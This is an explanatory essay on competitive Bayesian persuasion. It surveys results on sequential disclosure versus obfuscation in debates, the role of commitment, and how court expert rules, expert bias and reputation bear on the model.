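Li and Norman show that, with any number of senders, for every subgame-perfect equilibrium there is another that leads to the same actions in the same states, but in which the first sender provides all the information. They compare this to the revelation principle, which lets a modeller replace a complicated procedure with one in which people simply report what they know. In their proof, the first sender runs the combined experiment that all the senders would have run between them. No later sender wants to change this experiment, because he could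 have made the same change in the original equilibrium and didn't want to.

They also simplify the search for the best outcome. When there are finitely many states and actions, each action is best for the decision maker over some region of beliefs, and only the corners of these regions matter. In the trial, the corners are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the judge breaks ties for the attorney, the attorney is willing to leave her belief at any of the three. The prosecutor then only has to choose probabilities for these three beliefs that make the average 0.3. The judge convicts only at a belief of 1, so he uses 0 and 1.

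Wu shows that if the receiver can break ties in any way, the first sender can't always provide all the information alone. A later sender who adds nothing must be content to leave each message as it is. If he provides the information himself, he needs to be content with it only on average, so he can accept a bad message in return for a good one. Some outcomes therefore require more than one sender to speak. This can't happen if every sender after the first can do as well when the receiver breaks ties against him as when she breaks them in his favour. Wu notes that the courtroom example meets this condition.

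Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk observe (Observation 2) that the equilibrium outcome is unique for generic utility functions, that is, for all but exceptional ones. The respondent's utility alone determines which outcomes are unimprovable. If two of them are equally good for the accuser, a slight change in her utility will break the tie without changing the set of unimprovable outcomes. This argument doesn't apply if the parties' utilities are linked, as when one side's gain is always the other's loss, because changing her utility then changes his too and may change that set.

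### A debate that both sides would prefer to keep vague

In the trial, the two parties want opposite things, so they have nothing to bargain over. An example from Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk shows what can happen when they have a common interest in hiding part of the truth. The state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Half of the citizens support the accuser if the expected state is above 1/3, and the other half support her if it is above 2/3. Each party's payoff is the square of its share of support:

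| Expected state | Share supporting the accuser | Accuser's payoff | Respondent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 1/3 and up to 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Above 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Half of the support is worth a quarter as much as all of it, so both parties would prefer a 50% chance of winning all of it to a guaranteed half.

With full disclosure, each row of the table has probability 1/3, so each party expects (0 + 1/4 + 1)/3, or 5/12. Suppose instead that the citizens learn only whether the state is above 1/2. Their estimate is then 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. Either way, all of them support the same side, so each party expects 1/2. Both parties therefore prefer this cutoff to full disclosure.

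Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk use the example only to make this comparison. Solving the rest of the game under sequential disclosure shows that the parties cannot keep to the cutoff, even though both would gain if they did.

Suppose the accuser prepares the cutoff. When the message is "below 1/2", the respondent already has everyone's support and adds nothing. When it is "above 1/2", he has no support, and the states from 1/2 to 1 are equally likely. He can't bring the estimate down to 1/3, because every remaining state is higher, but he can bring it down to 2/3 for the states from 1/2 to 5/6, which average 2/3, by grouping them and revealing the rest. Half of the citizens support him whenever the state is in this group, which has probability 1/3. His expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/4, or 7/12.

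The accuser gets 1/4 when the state is between 1/2 and 5/6, and 1 when it is higher. Her expected payoff is 1/3 × 1/4 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/4, which is less than the 5/12 she would have got by revealing everything.

| What the citizens learn | Accuser | Respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the state is above 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The same, plus the respondent's best addition | 1/4 | 7/12 |
| The exact state | 5/12 | 5/12 |

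To find the equilibrium, it remains to check whether the accuser could get more than 5/12 from some other outcome that the respondent would leave alone. She can't, as a comparison with full disclosure shows for each kind of message:

- **Messages that leave the estimate above 2/3.** These can come only from states above 2/3. If lower states were mixed in, the respondent would group them with just enough higher ones to bring the estimate for that group down to 2/3. The accuser gets 1 from such a message, the same as if she had revealed the state.
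- **Messages that leave the estimate at or below 1/3.** She gets nothing from these, so she would do at least as well by revealing the state.
- **Messages that leave the estimate between 1/3 and 2/3.** She gets 1/4. She can gain on full disclosure only by including states below 1/3, which would otherwise give her nothing. But if the estimate is below 2/3, the respondent will single out some of those low states and win everyone's support there. He might leave them alone only if the estimate is exactly 2/3, when singling them out would push the rest of the group above 2/3. To average 2/3, the message must then include at least as much probability from states above 2/3 as from states below 1/3, because no state is more than 1/3 above 2/3 and the low states are all at least 1/3 below it. She gains 1/4 on each low state and loses 3/4 on each high one, so she is worse off overall.

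Each party therefore gets 5/12 in equilibrium. The accuser can achieve this by revealing only which third of the range the state lies in, since the citizens respond the same way to every state within a third.

### Bound to the audience but not to each other

The respondent might try to influence the accuser by threatening to reveal everything if she prepares the cutoff. Nash equilibrium allows this threat. If she expects him to reveal everything whatever she does, she gets 5/12 from any strategy and may as well reveal everything herself, in which case he never has to carry out the threat.

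Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out the respondent's threat to reveal everything. Once the accuser has prepared the cutoff, revealing everything would give him 5/12, while his best reply would give him 7/12. He could commit to either reply as a script at that point, so his ability to commit does not make the threat credible. The threat's lack of credibility does not help the accuser here, because his best reply leaves her with 1/4 instead of the 5/12 she would get if he revealed everything.

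A promise to leave the cutoff alone fails for the same reason. He would get 1/2 by keeping it and 7/12 by breaking it. The accuser foresees this and reveals everything, so both end up with 5/12.

The outcome changes if the respondent can commit to a reply rule before the accuser prepares anything. He could choose this one:

- If the accuser reveals only whether the state is above 1/2, add nothing.
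- If she prepares anything else, reveal everything.

She now gets 1/2 from the cutoff and 5/12 from any other strategy, so she prepares the cutoff and both parties get 1/2. If he were not committed to the rule, he would break the promise in its first line, and he would abandon the threat in its second line whenever he had a better reply.

He could use the same power to demand more for himself. Suppose he promises to add nothing only if she reveals whether the state is above 0.58. The states below that point average 0.29, so everyone supports him there, and those above it average 0.79, so everyone supports her. She gets 0.42, still slightly more than 5/12, and he gets 0.58. He can't do much better, because the two payoffs never add up to more than 1 and she can always secure 5/12 by revealing everything, which leaves at most 7/12 for him.

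Committing early to a single script wouldn't be enough for the respondent, because a script can depend on the accuser's message and the state, but not on the strategy that produced the message. Suppose he commits to adding nothing when she correctly reports that the state is above or below 1/2, and to revealing the state after any other message. She could then prepare to report the exact state whenever it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and to use the "above" and "below" messages otherwise. She would win half of the citizens in those middle states, where the cutoff would have won her nobody, and her expected payoff would be 1/2 + 1/6 × 1/4, or 13/24. The respondent would get 1/3 + 1/6 × 1/4, or 3/8, which is less than the 5/12 he gets without early commitment.

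The order in which parties commit can therefore differ from the order in which they speak, and the exact scope of the early commitment matters. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (Su and Subramanian, 2022) separates the two orders in a model with two senders who each know something about the state. The sender who signals last can commit either first or last, and Su and Subramanian point out that this choice could significantly change both sides' equilibrium strategies and payoffs. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk's respondent both commits and speaks last, so he cannot reassure the accuser before she prepares.

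## What the assumption implies about how much the audience learns

The trial example ends in full disclosure, but it would have ended in silence if the attorney could have blurred the prosecutor's findings. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk ask how far this contrast extends to other parties and audiences. The answer isn't obvious, because an accuser adapts to the reply she expects and might, for instance, disclose more if her opponent will blur some of it.

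### Adding and blurring

Let F be the distribution of the state itself, which is also the distribution of the citizens' estimates under full disclosure. Let μ_A be the distribution of estimates that the accuser's message alone would produce, and μ_R the distribution after the respondent's reply. The symbol ≽ means "at least as informative as". The two games restrict the respondent as follows:

Sequential disclosure: F ≽ μ_R ≽ μ_A

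Sequential obfuscation: μ_A ≽ μ_R

Suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the accuser reports only whether it is above or below 1/2. From her report alone, the citizens would estimate the state at 3/4 or 1/4. A respondent who can add information might also reveal whether the state is above 3/4, which would split the upper estimate into 5/8 and 7/8. A respondent who can only blur might pass on half of the "above" reports and replace the other half, along with all "below" reports, with "unclear". Citizens who hear "unclear" would then estimate the state at 5/12.

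This blurring works only if the citizens never see the accuser's original report. If they saw it, they would ignore the word "unclear" and return to a belief of 1/4 or 3/4, so the model lets them hear only the respondent's message.

The paper describes toxic arguments as blame, contempt and negative criticism that make the opponent seem not worth listening to, but its formal constraint fits distraction better than insult. Citizens who have read an audit and understand how it was done have no reason to revise their estimate because someone insults the auditor, so the respondent has to keep citizens from absorbing the audit in the first place.

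The two constraints also require different commitments. Under disclosure, a party must be unable to suppress the results of an investigation it has ordered. Under obfuscation, the respondent must also be bound to a method of blurring before he knows what he will blur, as with the uproar over the audit.

With only one party, revealing part of a hidden state and blurring part of a known one produce the same set of outcomes. They differ when a second party can move the outcome in only one direction. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators*, study a sender whose messages reach the receiver through intermediaries. They find that she never benefits from having a single intermediary, because she could have sent any information he passes on herself.

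### What each party can enforce alone

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show in Proposition 1 that sequential obfuscation cannot lead to a more informative outcome than sequential disclosure, unless both parties are indifferent between the two outcomes.

To see why, suppose the obfuscation outcome were more informative than the disclosure outcome. In the disclosure game, the respondent could have reached the obfuscation outcome by adding information but didn't, so he likes the disclosure outcome at least as much. In the obfuscation game, he could have reached the disclosure outcome by blurring but didn't, so he likes the obfuscation outcome at least as much. He must therefore be indifferent between them, and would leave either outcome unchanged in either game. This means the accuser could have obtained either outcome in either game, so she must be indifferent too.

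Many pairs of outcomes can't be ranked by how informative they are, so the proposition doesn't establish that constructive debates are always more informative. Stronger results concern what one party can guarantee whatever the other does. Either party can ensure that the citizens learn the state under disclosure, and that they learn nothing under obfuscation. To prevent learning under obfuscation, the accuser can send an empty message, which leaves the respondent no information to obscure, and the respondent can completely obscure whatever the accuser sends.

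An outcome is *Pareto undominated* if no feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the other. Proposition 2 states that if full disclosure is Pareto undominated, it is an equilibrium outcome of sequential disclosure. Suppose the accuser considers another outcome that the respondent would not change. The respondent must like it at least as well as full disclosure, because he could have revealed the rest. If the accuser strictly preferred it, it would dominate full disclosure, which contradicts the assumption. Similarly, Proposition 3 states that if no disclosure is Pareto undominated, it is an equilibrium outcome of sequential obfuscation.

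These arguments compare average payoffs across all the states, so they depend on the parties not knowing the state when they prepare their strategies and being bound to those strategies afterwards. A respondent who already knew that the state was high would not care about his average payoff.

The second half of each proposition covers the opposite extreme, no disclosure. In a constructive debate, no disclosure is an equilibrium outcome if it is *Pareto dominant*, meaning that it dominates every other feasible outcome. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk add that, for generic preferences, it is not an equilibrium outcome otherwise.

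Their proof of this last claim has a gap. It assumes that an accuser who would gain from some disclosure would also gain from a very faint version of it, which the respondent would leave alone. But she may gain only from large changes in the estimate, and he may then disclose more and remove her gain. Suppose the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the respondent's payoff drops sharply once the estimate x passes 0.6. The accuser's payoff is 2x − 1.2x² up to 0.6, then rises to 1.05 at 0.8 and 1.08 at 1. Silence gives her 0.70. A report that moves the estimate to 0.4 or 0.8 would give her 0.72, but the respondent would split 0.8 into 0.6 and 1, leaving her with 0.69. No outcome that he would leave alone gives her more than 0.70, so she says nothing. Small changes in either payoff don't alter this. Silence in a constructive debate is therefore less exceptional than the proposition suggests.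 The corresponding claim about full disclosure in toxic debates rests on a symmetric argument.

### How much an extra supporter is worth

Three theorems identify payoffs that lead to the extremes. If q is the share of citizens who support the accuser, the ratio

u_A′(q) / u_R′(1 − q)

compares what she gains from one more supporter with what the respondent loses. The results depend on how this ratio changes as her support grows.

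| Ratio | Leading case | Sequential disclosure | Sequential obfuscation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | One side's gain is always the other's loss | Full disclosure | No disclosure |
| Decreasing | Both parties dislike risk | Varies | No disclosure |
| Increasing | Both parties like risk | Full disclosure, with log-concavity | Varies |

None of these results depends on the prior, so they hold however strongly it favours one of the parties.

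In the constant-ratio case (Theorem 1), u_R(1 − q) = b − c × u_A(q), where b and c are constants and c is positive. Any outcome that is better for one party is worse for the other, so no outcome dominates another, and Propositions 2 and 3 apply. It makes no difference which party prepares first. This case includes parties that care only about winning a majority and parties that value every supporter equally.

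There may be other equilibria. If types are evenly spread and each party's payoff is its share of support, the accuser's payoff equals the citizens' estimate, which averages to the same number whatever they learn. Every outcome is then an equilibrium in both games. Two further assumptions rule this out:

- The logarithm of the density of citizens' types is strictly concave. Such a density has a single peak, as a bell curve does.
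- The logarithm of each party's marginal utility is concave, so a party becomes less willing to gamble with its support as that support grows.

Together, these *log-concavity* conditions imply that as the estimate rises, the accuser's payoff curves upwards and then downwards, while the respondent's curves downwards and then upwards. Either curve may have only one of these parts. Roughly, a party wants to gamble on more information when it is behind and to protect its lead when it is ahead.

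**Decreasing ratio (Theorem 2).** The accuser's utility is now a concave function of the respondent's, u_A = h(u_R), and h is decreasing because she gains when he loses. For any outcome,

average of u_A = average of h(u_R) ≤ h(average of u_R)

If the outcome gives the respondent at least as much on average as silence would, the right-hand side is at most what silence would give her. So any outcome that is better than silence for one party is worse for the other, and by Proposition 3 silence is an equilibrium outcome of the toxic debate. It is the only equilibrium outcome if the ratio is strictly decreasing or the log-concavity conditions hold.

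The same parties may reveal everything in a constructive debate. In an example from the paper, each party's utility is the square root of its support, so both would prefer a guaranteed half of the citizens to an even chance of all or none. The share supporting the accuser at an estimate of x is 1 − e^(−x), which gives:

V_A(x) = √(1 − e^(−x)) and V_R(x) = √(e^(−x)) = e^(−x/2)

The accuser's payoff is concave in the estimate, but the respondent's is convex. He dislikes risk in his support, yet his support responds to the estimate in a way that makes him want to spread it. If every state from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the payoffs are:

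| | Accuser | Respondent |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.627 | 0.779 |
| Full disclosure | 0.580 | 0.787 |

In the constructive debate, the respondent reveals anything the accuser leaves out, so the citizens learn the state. This requires a script that binds him, because he would like to call off his experts whenever the state is high. In the toxic debate, the accuser says nothing and the respondent can't add anything. The citizens therefore learn nothing, even though neither debater drowns out the other and the respondent would have preferred them to know the truth.

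Risk aversion alone doesn't lead to disclosure in the constructive debate. If types are evenly spread, the same square roots make both payoffs concave in the estimate, so both parties prefer silence to everything else.

When the ratio is increasing and the log-concavity conditions hold, full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome of sequential disclosure (Theorem 3). The ranges of estimates in which the two parties want to gamble together cover every possible estimate, so any message that leaves the state in doubt gives at least one party a reason to reveal more. The proof shows that whenever the respondent would reveal nothing more after such a message, the accuser strictly prefers to reveal the state.

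Proposition 2 can't replace the log-concavity conditions here, because full disclosure may be dominated. In the earlier example with thresholds at 1/3 and 2/3, the ratio is increasing, but both parties would rather reveal only whether the state is above 1/2.

### The reading in terms of political regimes

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk associate a decreasing ratio with democracies, where they suggest a minority party gains more from extra support than the majority party loses. They offer Theorem 2 as a possible explanation of why democracies "are often not very good in digging out the truth". They associate an increasing ratio with authoritarian regimes, where the majority gains more from crushing the opposition than the opposition loses. Constructive debate would then expose the truth, which they suggest may be why such regimes are so keen to discredit or silence their opponents.

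The theorems give this reading only weak support. They concern the curvature of payoffs, and the paper presents no evidence that parties in the two kinds of regime have payoffs of these shapes. Parties that care only about winning a majority have a constant ratio under any constitution, and Theorem 1 then applies to both regimes.

The account of authoritarian regimes has a further problem, because exposing the truth need not hurt the ruling party. Suppose each party's utility is the square of its support, and states and types are evenly spread. The ratio is increasing, and each party gets 1/3 from full disclosure and 1/4 from silence. Both payoffs are convex, so both parties prefer full disclosure to everything else, and it is an equilibrium outcome even when the respondent can blur. (An even spread of types is not quite strictly log-concave, but a slightly peaked distribution gives nearly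 the same payoffs.) Such a ruling party has no reason to silence anybody, so to explain censorship, a model would need a stage where the ruling party chooses the kind of debate, and payoffs that make it prefer the toxic kind.

### Preparing at the same time

So far, the respondent has seen the accuser's strategy before choosing his own. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) study parties who choose their investigations simultaneously and can only add to what the others reveal. An outcome is then an equilibrium if and only if no party wants to add information to it. This result requires at least two parties with access to the same investigations. It also requires that, whatever the others provide, each party can raise the audience's information to any more informative feasible level, which they call *Blackwell-connectedness*.

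Full disclosure always passes this test, since nobody can add to it. It is an equilibrium even if every party dislikes it, because a party whose opponent reveals everything gains nothing by holding back. In the earlier example of two parties with square-root utilities and evenly spread states and types, each party gets about 0.71 from silence and 0.67 from full disclosure. Neither ever wants to add information, so every feasible outcome is an equilibrium. When the accuser prepares first, she chooses silence and the respondent adds nothing.

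Gentzkow and Kamenica regard the overly informative equilibria as miscoordination. If one equilibrium outcome is more informative than another, every party likes the less informative one at least as much, because otherwise someone would have deviated to the more informative one. They therefore focus on the least informative equilibria. The mere existence of a fully revealing equilibrium is weak evidence that competition brings out the truth.

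Simultaneous obfuscation has the opposite bias. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that disclosing nothing is always an equilibrium, because a party can't restore information its opponent has blurred. They have the parties prepare in sequence partly because the first party can then select among the outcomes that nobody wants to change, which generically leaves only one.

Blackwell-connectedness matters because competition can reduce information without it. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two drug companies can each reveal how well their own drug works for a given consumer, but not how well the other's does. Each drug works well with probability 0.2. Half of the consumers always buy the more promising drug, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work well. The companies' market shares are:

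| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Company 1 reveals | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.34, 0.34 |

Each company does better by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so consumers learn nothing, even though both companies would gain from an agreement to reveal. If each company could also test its competitor's drug, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that Blackwell-connectedness is necessary and sufficient to ensure that competition never leaves the audience with less information than collusion would, whatever the parties' preferences.

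Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk give each party a similar freedom in their disclosure game by letting it investigate the whole state. Commitment to a prepared strategy doesn't provide that freedom. A debate in which each side's experts can speak only about that side's record needs a different model.

### Opponents with nothing in common

The problem of too many equilibria largely disappears when one party's gain is always the other's loss. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that, under their conditions, only the most informative outcomes can occur in equilibrium in such a contest, provided the parties are never both indifferent between two outcomes.

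In that model, the parties can coordinate the errors in their investigations, as two experts can when they analyse the same sample. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, obtain a similar result for parties whose investigations are independent given the true state. With two possible states, every equilibrium reveals the truth unless both parties are indifferent to everything the audience might learn.

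In the trial, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. By revealing everything, the prosecutor can secure a conviction with probability 0.3, and the attorney can secure an acquittal with probability 0.7. These probabilities add up to 1, so neither side can get more in equilibrium. If the attorney prepares a test that clears half of the innocent defendants and shows nothing about anyone else, 30 guilty and 35 innocent defendants out of 100 remain uncleared. The prosecutor can prepare an independent test that gives the label "guilty" to every guilty defendant and to six in seven innocent ones. Among the uncleared, the label covers 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the judge convicts all 60.

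If the attorney's test clears nine in ten innocent defendants, only seven remain with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge convicts all 37 even if the prosecutor adds nothing. Whenever the attorney leaves any doubt, the prosecutor has a reply that gets him more than 0.3, so the attorney reveals everything in every equilibrium.

The prosecutor's test would fail if he could suppress unfavourable results without the judge knowing. As in the other disclosure results, the parties must be bound to report whatever their experiments find. Ravindran and Cui also require a wide enough choice of experiments. They show that zero-sum competition can reduce information when the choice is very limited.

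With more than two states, the audience learns the true state in every equilibrium if and only if, for each pair of states, some party's payoff is nonlinear in the audience's belief when only those two remain possible. In one example, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports for a politician on whether the threat from climate change is low, medium or high. If she would choose a different policy for each level, she learns the level. If she would pass the same strong law for a medium or a high threat, in some equilibria she remains unsure which of the two it is, but she still chooses the policy she would choose with full information.

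The parties don't have to be perfectly opposed. Ravindran and Cui show that the information revealed in equilibrium approaches full disclosure as preferences satisfying this condition approach a zero-sum contest.

### Whether it helps to let the second party look

When debaters prepare in sequence, the respondent can tailor his script to the accuser's. Li and Norman find that, for generic preferences, this never produces a more informative outcome for the audience than preparing simultaneously. With two states, simultaneous preparation is always at least as informative.

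When the parties prepare simultaneously, a party adds information whenever doing so helps it directly. When they prepare in sequence, it also has to consider what the parties after it will add. Gentzkow and Kamenica explain that a party may therefore withhold something it would like to reveal, because revealing it would prompt others to reveal more.

Li and Norman's comparison covers only simultaneous equilibria in which nobody randomises between experiments, and it assumes that experiments can be correlated in any way. They show that the sequential debate can be more informative if either condition is dropped. Zero-sum debates fit the general pattern. Ravindran and Cui prove that if, for some order of speaking, every equilibrium of the sequential debate reveals the truth, then so does every equilibrium of the simultaneous one, but the converse does not hold.

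Li and Norman show that adding a party who prepares before everyone else can't make the outcome less informative, but adding one at the end can. In their example with a prior above 2/3, sender 1 alone would leave the decision maker with a belief of 1/2 or 1. If sender 2 is added after him, sender 1 leaves her with 2/3 or 1, which is less informative. Sender 1 would gain by splitting the belief of 2/3 into 1/2 and 1 if he were alone, but sender 2 would respond to a belief of 1/2 by splitting it into 0 and 2/3.

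### One speech or many

If a committed debate followed Li and Norman's one-step equilibria, in which only the first party discloses anything, the transcript would be short.

Li and Norman argue that two possible reasons for wanting several turns don't hold in their model. A party might want to hold something back to avoid provoking an opponent, but in equilibrium the opponent foresees the later disclosure, so delaying it doesn't keep him quiet. A party might also want to answer what the opponent said in between, but it can do all of its answering on its last turn.

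Li and Norman attribute the rebuttals in real trials to limits on how much one argument can convey, or to the parties knowing different things. Their result therefore depends on the parties being able to prepare any experiment they like and having no private knowledge, as well as on their commitment to what they prepared.

Koessler, Laclau and colleagues (2022) examine the role of such limits directly in *Long information design*. Two parties with opposite preferences disclose public information to one decision maker, period after period, until neither wants to reveal more. If the parties can use any disclosure policy, all the information comes out in a single period. If their policies are constrained, the number of periods in which they disclose something may be unbounded. This supports Li and Norman's explanation, since constraints on disclosure can produce a long exchange even between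 parties who must report their results.

A longer exchange isn't necessarily more informative. Koessler and colleagues apply their model to sellers who compete by demonstrating their products, and find that the buyer learns more when each seller can disclose only at a predetermined time. The buyer learns most when the sellers take one turn each and the seller she initially favoured goes last.

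## Reasons to accept the assumption, and objections to each

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk defend full commitment briefly. Debaters do most of their work beforehand, and once the debate begins they cannot conjure up new evidence or control what their experts say. Other economists add that a party may keep to its plan to protect its reputation. The model also relies on the citizens' knowledge of both strategies, since they could not otherwise interpret what they hear. The case for the assumption therefore has four premises:

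1. Arguments and evidence take time to prepare.
2. A party cannot control its experts.
3. A party that abandons its plan damages its reputation.
4. The audience knows both parties' strategies.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. (The parties must also be ignorant of the state when they prepare, but that concerns what they know, not what binds them.)

### Arguments and evidence take time to prepare

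An economist can't reanalyse years of records during a one-evening debate. A trial leaves more time for new work, so courts set deadlines and penalties.

*Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the US federal rules on sharing evidence before a civil trial. Under Rule 26(a)(2), an expert hired to testify must sign a report that contains every opinion they will express, their reasons, the data they considered and their pay. The other side must receive the report at least 90 days before trial, unless the court or the parties arrange otherwise. Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party that fails to disclose required information or a witness cannot use that information or witness at trial, unless the failure was substantially justified or harmless.

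England and Wales have similar rules. Under the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*, which covers experts in civil cases, a party needs the court's permission to use a report it has not disclosed. Once a party has disclosed a report, any other party may use it as evidence. A claimant who regrets her engineer's report can decline to rely on it, but she can't stop the defendant from using it.

Courts apply such rules with some flexibility. The US District Court for the District of Idaho lists four factors for deciding whether a late disclosure was justified or harmless: the surprise to the other side, its ability to repair the damage, the likely disruption to the trial, and bad faith. Rule 26(e) even requires a party to correct its expert's report if it learns that the report is materially wrong or incomplete, normally by 30 days before trial. The parties' scripts therefore become firm around that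 date rather than when they hire their experts.

Rebuttal reports are compatible with the model if they only add information and the exchange ends on schedule. They look like a more serious objection because their writers have already read the other side's findings, and Rule 26 normally allows 30 days for them. But the respondent in the bribery example gained nothing by waiting for the audit, since his best reply to each possible finding was the same whether he chose it before or after the audit.

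Courts do enforce an end to rebuttals. In a 2024 case, the company Wavetronix served reply reports after the experts who wrote them had answered questions under oath. It argued that Rule 26 allowed this. The US District Court for the Western District of Texas struck out the reports because Wavetronix's reading of the rule would create a "never-ending right" to file rebuttals.

The schedule matters more in a debate than for a lone speaker. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a lone sender who has chosen his best investigation never wants to investigate further, whatever it finds. A sender with an opponent might want to. In Li and Norman's model, an earlier sender has to settle for beliefs that later senders won't refine. If he could run another experiment after they had finished, he might move the decision maker to beliefs he liked better, because nobody would be left to respond.

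Cross-examination is live argument, since a lawyer can choose each question after hearing the previous answer. In a federal civil case, though, she has usually had the expert's report for weeks and may question him under oath before the trial, so she can prepare for most of his answers. If her questions only bring out more information, choosing them late is no more of a problem for the model than a rebuttal report is. If she uses them to confuse the expert, the timing matters, because she will do so only when his evidence hurts her side, and the jury can draw conclusions from that.

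Outside court, whether the premise holds depends on the kind of argument. Toxic arguments need little preparation, since a debater can think of an insult on the spot. The need to prepare therefore constrains a party that wants to add information much more than one that wants to obscure it.

This is a difficulty for the model because its prediction about toxic debates depends more on commitment than its other prediction does. In the earlier example where the accuser needs 60 percent support, binding the respondent to a script cuts her chance of winning from 0.4 to 0 if he can blur her proof, but makes no difference if he can only add information.

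### A party cannot control its experts

Rule 35.3 in England and Wales requires experts to help the court on matters within their expertise. This duty overrides any obligation to the people who instruct or pay them. Experts still owe those people reasonable skill and care, according to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014). Under the practice direction that accompanies the rule, which the accountancy body ACCA summarises in *Ministry of Justice civil procedure rules Practice Direction 35* (2023), experts should not act as advocates.

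The court can also use an expert's independence by directing the two sides' experts to discuss the case and write the court a statement of where they agree and disagree. Their agreement doesn't bind the parties, but an expert may still concede a point in the statement that his client wanted to defend.

Experts do not always comply with this duty. The law firm Fenwick Elliott quotes an English judge, Mr Justice Fraser, on a "worrying trend" of failures to do so. That is one judge's impression, but there is also experimental evidence that experts lean towards the side that hires them. In a study published in 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their case files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution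 tended to give the offenders higher risk scores.

Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, the difference can't be due to lawyers choosing sympathetic experts. But the participants scored files rather than testifying, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this leaning would remain under cross-examination.

A biased expert can still fit the model. If a prosecutor picks a psychologist who is known to overestimate danger, he has chosen an information structure, just as he would by picking a test with a high error rate. The same is true of an expert whose opinion shifts towards his employer's side without any prompting, as long as the judge knows how far it shifts.

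If the judge doesn't know that the expert has changed his strategy, she will misread his report. Suppose the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and the expert would normally incriminate every guilty defendant and two in seven innocent ones. Working for the prosecution, he incriminates four in seven innocent ones instead. After an incriminating report, a judge who is unaware of the change puts the probability of guilt at 0.6 and convicts. The correct probability is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, at which she would acquit.

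However, commitment rules out steering an expert after the facts emerge. Suppose the expert concludes that the defendant is innocent, and the prosecutor persuades him to call the evidence inconclusive. The message then depends on what the prosecutor wants after seeing the result.

Outsiders may find this hard to detect. US Rule 26(b)(4) protects drafts of an expert's report and most of his communications with the lawyers. In England, the report must state the substance of all material instructions, including oral ones, but the court restricts questions about them unless it has reason to doubt that statement.

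A further difficulty is that a strict duty to the court limits the strategies a party can choose. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk let a party choose any information structure, however vague or biased. If every expert gave the court a full and impartial opinion, a prosecutor could not find one who incriminated exactly three in seven innocent defendants. Part 35 also allows the court to order a single joint expert, and to select that expert if the two sides can't agree. The parties then have no control over the expert's testimony, but they also have much less of a strategy to commit to.

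### Breaking a plan costs reputation

Suppose the prosecutor's test has the usual 3/7 error rate and comes out "innocent". If he reports "guilty" instead, he gains one conviction. Suppose also that auditors later check half of his reports against the laboratory's records, and that judges never again believe a prosecutor who has lied. Being caught would cut his expected convictions from 0.6 per case to 0. By lying, he therefore loses an average of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 convictions for each future case he expects to bring.

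He will tell the truth only if he expects at least 1/0.3, or about 3.3, more cases. If every case has the same chance of being followed by another, that chance has to be at least 77 percent. In a one-off debate the chance is zero, so reputation gives him no reason to keep to his plan.

A long series of debates with a known end doesn't solve the problem. The judge won't believe the prosecutor in the last case, because he has no reputation left to protect. He then has nothing to lose by lying in the second-to-last case, so she won't believe him there either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier case.

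Without the laboratory's records, it is also hard to tell whether he has broken his rule. The rule labels three in seven innocent defendants "guilty", so one such mistake doesn't show that he broke it. If ten defendants later turn out to have been innocent and he had called all ten guilty, he almost certainly broke the rule, because following it would produce that result only about once in 4,800 times. But if he had called five of them guilty, one or two lies could easily have gone unnoticed.

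People who take part in a one-off debate may have careers that outlast it. An expert witness's report in the US must list the cases in which he has testified over the previous four years, which helps opponents find out what he said before. He has reason to seem honest to judges, but he may also want to seem helpful to the lawyers who decide whether to hire him again.

Even a wish to impress the audience can discourage honest reporting. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) reviews models in which speakers who want to seem competent may tell listeners what they already believe, or make stronger claims than their information supports. Some models of repeated persuasion come close to the result under commitment, but only in special cases.

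### The audience knows the strategies

A US court can learn a good deal from an expert's report about how he reached his opinion. But a party can try out several experts in private. Rule 26(b)(4) ordinarily prevents the other side from finding out what the party learned from experts it consulted and decided not to call. English guidance likewise does not apply to an expert hired only for advice, unless the party later instructs him to give evidence.

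Such a party is like the prosecutor who ran his test twice and showed only the more incriminating result. A judge who doesn't know about the second run puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 and convicts, instead of putting it at about 0.39 and acquitting.

An opponent may also see a strategy imperfectly. In 1995, Kyle Bagwell showed that this can destroy the value of moving first. In his model, a follower sees the leader's action with a small chance of error. If neither player randomises, then under mild conditions the possible outcomes are the same as if both had moved at once, however small the chance of error.

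Suppose, for example, that the prosecutor can choose between two tests. The careful test incriminates every guilty defendant and two in seven innocent ones, while the sham test incriminates everybody. A clerk tells the judge which test the prosecutor used. If the clerk never makes a mistake, the prosecutor chooses the careful test and gets a conviction with probability 0.5.

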